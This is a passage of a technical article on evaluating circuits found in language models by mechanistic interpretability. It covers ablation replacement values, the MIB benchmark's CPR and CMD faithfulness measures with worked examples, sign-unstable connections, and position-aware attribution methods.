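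The separation was uneven across tasks. Performance in the preserved format held up well on four of the six tasks with examples and on three with instructions, so some heads probably serve both formats. Still, averaging over both formats would understate how much many of these heads matter for one format. Separate averages for each template or format avoid this, just as Held and Yang's separate scores for each language showed that one head helped only in Swahili.

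The third kind of variation concerns how well one circuit reproduces the model on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues call this sample-wise variance "largely benign". They measure a circuit's failure by

**unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output ÷ change in the full model's output)|,**

where the change is from the corrupted prompt to the original. The measure explodes when the full model's output barely changes. Suppose the full model's score rises by 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.21. The gap is 0.20 and the unfaithfulness is 20. On another prompt, the full model's score rises by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.50. The gap is larger, at 0.30, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.375.

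On one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and rose to around 80 with more connections. The most extreme values came from prompts where the full model's output changed least. The gap itself tended to be smaller on these prompts, but one would expect it to be larger if the circuits had failed there.

This argument does not address the concern of Méloux and colleagues, which is about a different quantity. They measured the effects of single connections exactly and without dividing by a small number, and found large variation. A component's effect can change sign while the circuit stays faithful, and a circuit's unfaithfulness can become very large even if no component's effect changes.

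Wu and colleagues also found that when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the contributions of the most important connections grow much more than those of the rest. Some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured may therefore reflect how strongly the model responds to each input, while the same connections keep the same roles. That would change the size of an effect but not its sign. But Wu and colleagues ranked connections by absolute score, so they did not test whether the signs stay the same.

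### The replacement value

The measured effect also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of a head's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing adds misleading information, either by making one input look like another or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

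They illustrate this with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If an ablation removes the component's information and the model responds sensibly, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Both ablations remove the original information, but the second also inserts false information.

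Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

**optimal constant = the value a that minimises the average loss when a replaces the component's output on every input.**

Li and Janson use gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean output, to find the constant replacement that gives the lowest loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss. Zero and the mean are constants too, so they cannot do better. Using outputs drawn from random other inputs gives an average of the losses from many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

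Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from using the component's output on a different, randomly chosen prompt. Most of the damage that these common methods measure is therefore spoofing and is weak evidence of what the component contributes.

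The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Component rankings from a counterfactual ablation that changed only the names in each prompt had a rank correlation of 0.907 with those from optimal ablation, 0.825 with those from mean ablation, and 0.590 with those from zero ablation. Changing only the names causes less spoofing than using a random prompt, probably because it keeps most of the signals consistent with one another.

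These results concern only the size of effects, because Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's own predictions, which discards the sign just as KL divergence does. Recovering the sign would require measuring loss against the correct answers.

With that change, the sign could depend on the replacement value. Suppose the intact model's average loss on the correct answers is 1.00. Mean ablation of a head raises it to 1.10, but replacing the head's output with the best constant lowers it to 0.95. If the score is the negative loss, the head effect is +0.10 with mean ablation and −0.05 with the best constant. The negative result would not prove that the head was harmful, because a constant fitted to the correct answers can improve the score by itself, for instance by favouring the most common answer in the dataset. Choosing the constant on one set of inputs and testing it on another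 would not remove this advantage if the same answer is common in both.

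## Should a circuit include the parts that hurt?

A circuit should include the parts that hurt if it is meant to explain everything a model does on a task, but not if it is meant to show what produces right answers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for finding circuits in language models, has a separate measure for each purpose. Earlier studies used the word "faithfulness" for both, and some searched for components with any effect but then judged the resulting circuit by how well it performed.

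The hand-built IOI circuit of GPT-2 small includes the negative name mover heads because Wang and colleagues wanted to explain the model's full behaviour. Sometimes the harmful parts are the main interest. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for the components behind gender bias. One of their prompts is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about whom "she" refers to. They kept only prompts on which bias led the model to the wrong profession, so a circuit without the harmful parts would have left out the components they were looking for.

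### Faithfulness at ten sizes

To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave its components intact and replace the outputs of all the others with those from a counterfactual prompt. For IOI, this prompt has a third name in place of the repeated one, so the sentence about Mary and John would end with "Bob gave a drink to". If m is the logit difference, then

**faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit).**

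The empty circuit has all its components replaced. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty one and 1 if it has the same logit difference as the full model. It can exceed 1 if the circuit omits parts that hurt. If the logit difference m is 0.5 for the empty circuit, 3.5 for the full model and 5.0 for the circuit, faithfulness is (5.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 1.5.

Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so the benchmark measures it at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the connections, the two measures are

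**CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk**

**CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.**

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas by joining the ten points with straight lines.

These areas depend mostly on the large circuits. The circuit with half the connections has a weight of 0.40, while the six circuits with 5% or fewer have a combined weight of 0.07. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included every connection would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random selection scores about the same, so even a random half of a model's connections recovers almost nothing.

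The table gives results for GPT-2 small on IOI.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Trained mask | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Gradient-based scores (EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 0.02 |

Training the mask selects connections that keep the predictions close to the full model's. The resulting circuits have a CPR near 1 and a CMD near 0, as expected if they match the model at most sizes. The gradient-based method's CPR of 1.85 means that its circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the full model does, so they can't accurately describe how the model behaves. This method's CMD of 0.03 comes from a different set of circuits, because the benchmark ranks components differently for the two measures.

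### Signed and absolute rankings

For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the components with the highest signed scores first, since these are most likely to raise performance. For CMD, they add those with the highest absolute scores first, so that strongly harmful components also enter early. They average a component's score over inputs before taking the absolute value, so the result corresponds to |M|. A component that helps on some inputs and hurts equally on others therefore ranks low for both measures.

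Suppose a model has four parts, which contribute +4, +2, +1 and −3 to the logit difference. If the contributions add up and the empty circuit scores 0, the full model scores 4. The table gives the circuit's faithfulness after each part is added. The last column uses a compromise that requires at least 60% of the parts in each circuit, rounded up, to be positive.

| Parts in the circuit | Signed ranking | Absolute ranking | At least 60% positive |
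|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (adds +4) | 1 (adds +4) | 1 (adds +4) |
| 2 | 1.5 (adds +2) | 0.25 (adds −3) | 1.5 (adds +2) |
| 3 | 1.75 (adds +1) | 0.75 (adds +2) | 0.75 (adds −3) |
| 4 | 1 (adds −3) | 1 (adds +1) | 1 (adds +1) |
| Average faithfulness | 1.3125 | 0.75 | 1.0625 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The two averages are simplified versions of CPR and CMD that weight all sizes equally. The signed ranking has the highest average faithfulness because it adds the harmful part last, but its circuits overshoot the full model's performance. The absolute ranking adds the harmful part second, before there are enough helpful parts to offset it, so faithfulness falls to 0.25.

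Under the compromise, a circuit of two needs two positive parts (60% of 2 is 1.2, rounded up). A circuit of three also needs only two, so the third place goes to the remaining part with the largest absolute value, −3. The average distance is 0.1875, and no other order of adding the parts gives a lower one. Choosing each circuit from scratch could lower it to 0.125, by using +4 and +1 for the circuit of two. But that would require comparing combinations of parts, which is impractical for a model with tens of thousands of connections.

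### Connections with unstable signs

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) proposed the compromise in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry in a competition based on the benchmark. They tried to select better circuits using the scores from EAP-IG, the gradient-based method in the table of results for GPT-2 small.

They first computed the scores on ten samples of the data. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of connections had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others. In Qwen-2.5, with half a billion parameters, the share was 6.5% on multiple-choice questions about colours. These figures exclude connections with an average score of practically zero. At least as many connections must have effects that change sign between prompts, because a sample's average can be negative only if some of its prompts have negative scores.

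Nikankin and colleagues suspected that unstable signs indicate noisy scores, and used bootstrapping to remove such connections. They drew ten new datasets from the training prompts, with replacement, and scored every connection on each. If μ is the average of a connection's ten scores and σ is their standard deviation, they kept the connection only if the interval

**μ ± 1.96 × σ / √10**

lay entirely above or below a threshold, depending on the sign of μ.

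This filter is weaker than a standard 95% test. The standard deviation between bootstrap datasets already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. Suppose a connection has μ = 1 and σ = 0.8. The filter's interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so the connection passes if the threshold is zero. The standard interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6, which includes zero. If the scores are normally distributed, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the ten bootstrap scores is negative, so a connection can pass even when its sign is unstable.

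Like a signed mean, the filter can't distinguish a connection with almost no effect from one whose large effects cancel out, so the circuit may omit both.

The second change was the positive-negative ratio, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the minimum share of positive connections. For a circuit of k connections,

1. multiply the ratio by k and take that many connections with the highest positive scores;
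2. fill the remaining places with the highest absolute scores, whatever their sign.

Nikankin and colleagues introduced this rule because ranking by absolute score alone can select too many harmful connections, as in the worked example. They tested both changes on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 (two billion parameters). The table gives CMD on the validation data, and a lower CMD is better. ARC is a set of school science questions.

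| Model and task | Standard selection | With the bootstrap filter | With the positive-negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Gemma, ARC (easy) | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

The bootstrap filter improved CMD in two of the six cases and worsened it in four. For Qwen on IOI, CMD grew to about 11 times its original value. The positive-negative ratio improved CMD in three cases and worsened it in three, even though Nikankin and colleagues chose the ratio for each model and task using the same validation data.

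The filter worked better for CPR than for CMD. It improved CPR in all six cases, including a rise from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 on IOI. The difference may arise because the filter leaves large circuits incomplete. Missing connections may not lower CPR if many of them were harmful, but any departure from the full model worsens CMD.

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set with the highest total score. This raised total scores considerably but made the circuits only slightly more faithful, so inaccurate scores seem to limit the results more than the selection procedure does. When they combined this optimisation with the ratio, no single ratio suited every model. Raising the minimum share of positive connections from 30% to 60% improved CMD for GPT-2 and both Qwen tasks, worsened it for Gemma on IOI and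 multiple choice, and made no difference on ARC.

On separate test data, combining the optimisation with the ratio improved CMD in four of six cases, but the gains were small. The distance fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2, while it rose from 0.0658 to 0.0760 for Gemma on IOI. Combining the optimisation with the filter improved CPR, also in four of six cases. The largest gain was for Qwen on IOI, from 2.27 to 2.51.

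### Does CMD punish correct scores?

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object to CMD because "methods are penalized for correctly detecting negative components". If a method identifies a component as strongly harmful, the absolute ranking adds that component early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. The paper reports CMD only in an appendix.

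The worked example shows when the objection holds. Suppose a method scores the three helpful parts correctly and estimates the harmful part as follows:

| Estimate for the −3 part | Average distance from 1, absolute ranking | Average faithfulness, signed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (correct) | 0.25 | 1.3125 |
| −1.5 (half the true size) | 0.1875 | 1.3125 |
| −0.5 (almost missed) | 0.3125 | 1.3125 |
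| +3 (wrong sign) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Here, a method that scores the harmful part correctly gets a better distance than one that almost misses it, but a method that underestimates the harm by half gets the best distance. Getting the sign wrong doesn't change the distance, because the absolute ranking ignores signs, but it sharply lowers average faithfulness under the signed ranking.

The objection is stronger when the harmful part is larger than any single helpful one. Suppose the contributions are +2, +2, +2 and −3, so that the full model scores 3. A correct absolute ranking adds −3 first, so faithfulness goes from −1 to −0.33, 0.33 and finally 1, and its average distance from 1 is 1.00. A less accurate method that almost misses the harmful part adds it last and gets a much better average distance of 0.42.

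The absolute ranking causes this problem, rather than the distance itself. In the first example, +4, +2 and −3 together have a faithfulness of 0.75, while the three helpful parts have 1.75. A circuit that includes harmful parts and enough helpful parts to offset them can therefore be closer to the full model than one without the harmful parts. The benchmark also accepts ready-made circuits instead of scores, so researchers can select parts by another rule and still compare CMD.

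Edin and colleagues developed a gradient-based method called GIM to deal with a form of self-repair inside attention heads. When a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information, reducing the attention score of one position shifts attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged. Both scores therefore have a gradient near zero, although lowering both together would change the output. During the backward pass, GIM recalculates the attention weights to spread them more evenly, which lets other positions affect the gradient. It also treats the final scale of each LayerNorm as fixed and corrects for double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

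GIM had an average CPR of 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. Both had an average CMD of 0.07. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM has a higher CPR because it better distinguishes helpful from harmful connections, which only CPR rewards. The example with the wrong sign shows that this explanation is possible, but they didn't test it by comparing the signs of GIM's scores with those from exact patching.

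### Where the methods stand

Three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers conclude that no method clearly won, because the best one depended on the measure. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. The best CPR came from an ensemble that averages the scores of three gradient-based methods and a trained mask.

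A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, the combined method of Nikankin and colleagues had a better CPR than EAP-IG-inputs (1.22 against 1.05) but a worse CMD (0.45 against 0.14). On the same task with Qwen-2.5, GIM had about twice the CPR of the ensemble (2.47 against 1.22) but a worse CMD (0.10 against 0.04).

Arad and colleagues suggest that removing connections with inconsistent effects may bring a circuit's behaviour closer to the full model's. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the bootstrap filter alone increased the distance between the two in most of the validation results.

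Papers published in 2026 still use these measures to evaluate methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a gradient-based method, had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports a new method with CPR and CMD comparable to those of existing gradient-based methods on three tasks and four model families.

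Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise CPR for rewarding circuits that overshoot the full model, and both CPR and CMD for giving little weight to small circuits, although finding a small circuit is usually the goal. On a subject-verb agreement task with Qwen3-1.7B, they compare a faithfulness curve that rises early with one that rises late and then overshoots, and both measures score the late one better. They instead use a summary that gives more weight to results from small circuits.

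They also measure what happens when the circuit itself is removed:

**kill = (m of the full model − m without the circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit).**

If contributions add up, as in the worked example, kill equals faithfulness at every size. The two differ when parts can replace one another. Suppose either of two heads can do the whole task. A circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its kill is 0 because the other head takes over.

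A circuit can have a high kill because it contains components that every task needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other tasks:

**net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill).**

The limit of 1 gives no extra credit for overshooting. The limit of 0 prevents an improvement on one task from cancelling damage to another. The per-direction averages similarly prevent opposite effects on different inputs from cancelling, but they count effects in both directions, while here only the damage counts.

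Their search method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads instead of single heads:

1. It draws many sets of heads and replaces their outputs with those from a counterfactual prompt.
2. It holds some later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate.
3. It makes heads more likely to appear in later sets if replacing them lowers the score more.
4. It gradually reduces the size of the sets, to separate the important heads from those that merely appeared alongside them.

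With this objective, a head that hurts performance should usually rank low, because replacing it offsets some of the damage from replacing the others. JuntaLearner is therefore suited to finding the parts a model needs to succeed, but not to explaining everything the model does.

Holding later components fixed can change which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's name movers and backup heads on IOI. When later components were free to change, the effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backup heads. With some later components fixed, it was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backup heads.

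Across five tasks and three models, JuntaLearner did better than gradient-based methods on kill and net, and at least as well as exact patching of single heads. On the benchmark's public test data, it also did better on kill, net and CMD than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method.

All these measures describe a task with one circuit or one ranking. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model uses different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, a difference that a single circuit could hide. Effects can cancel in a component's score across prompts, and also across positions within one prompt.

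### Opposite effects at different positions

Most automatic searches add up a connection's scores over all token positions, then include the connection everywhere or nowhere. Suppose two connections have the following scores at two positions:

| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −4 | +1 | 9 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |

The sum ranks B above A, although A has a much larger effect at both positions. Scoring the positions separately avoids this problem and allows more precise circuits. To find what makes the model succeed, one can include A at position 1 only, which adds 5 to the score instead of 1, but one should include A at both positions to explain the full behaviour.

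Summing absolute values prevents the cancellation but can overrate connections that have small effects at every position. A connection that scores +1 at each of ten positions would total 10 and rank above A.

Haklay and colleagues measured how much cancellation matters for GPT-2 small on IOI by ranking the model's connections in two ways. The first added up absolute scores over all positions and examples. The second added up signed scores within each example before taking absolute values. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was used on different subsets of the data. For the top 10%, the difference was 12.1%, compared with 2.3% between subsets.

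An alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives each connection a separate score at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention heads carry information between positions, by estimating how a head's output would change if the query, key or value at one position came from the counterfactual prompt.

The first test of the method used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a later year. It used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were about as faithful. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on the gender-bias task.

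Avoiding cancellation may account for only part of this gain. If the model needs a connection at only one position, an ordinary circuit must still include it at every position, so it would be larger even if no effects cancelled. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

Scoring positions separately is harder when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject and the starting year, so that "war" and "Black Plague" count as the same position. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. A language model can choose the spans. When the researchers also told it which tokens most influenced the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human choices.

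When the language model chose spans without that information, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span, whereas the human version separated the first two digits from the last two. The small circuits based on the single span were less faithful. The method adds up signed scores within each span, then averages the totals over all examples, so opposing effects can still cancel between tokens in the same span and between prompts.
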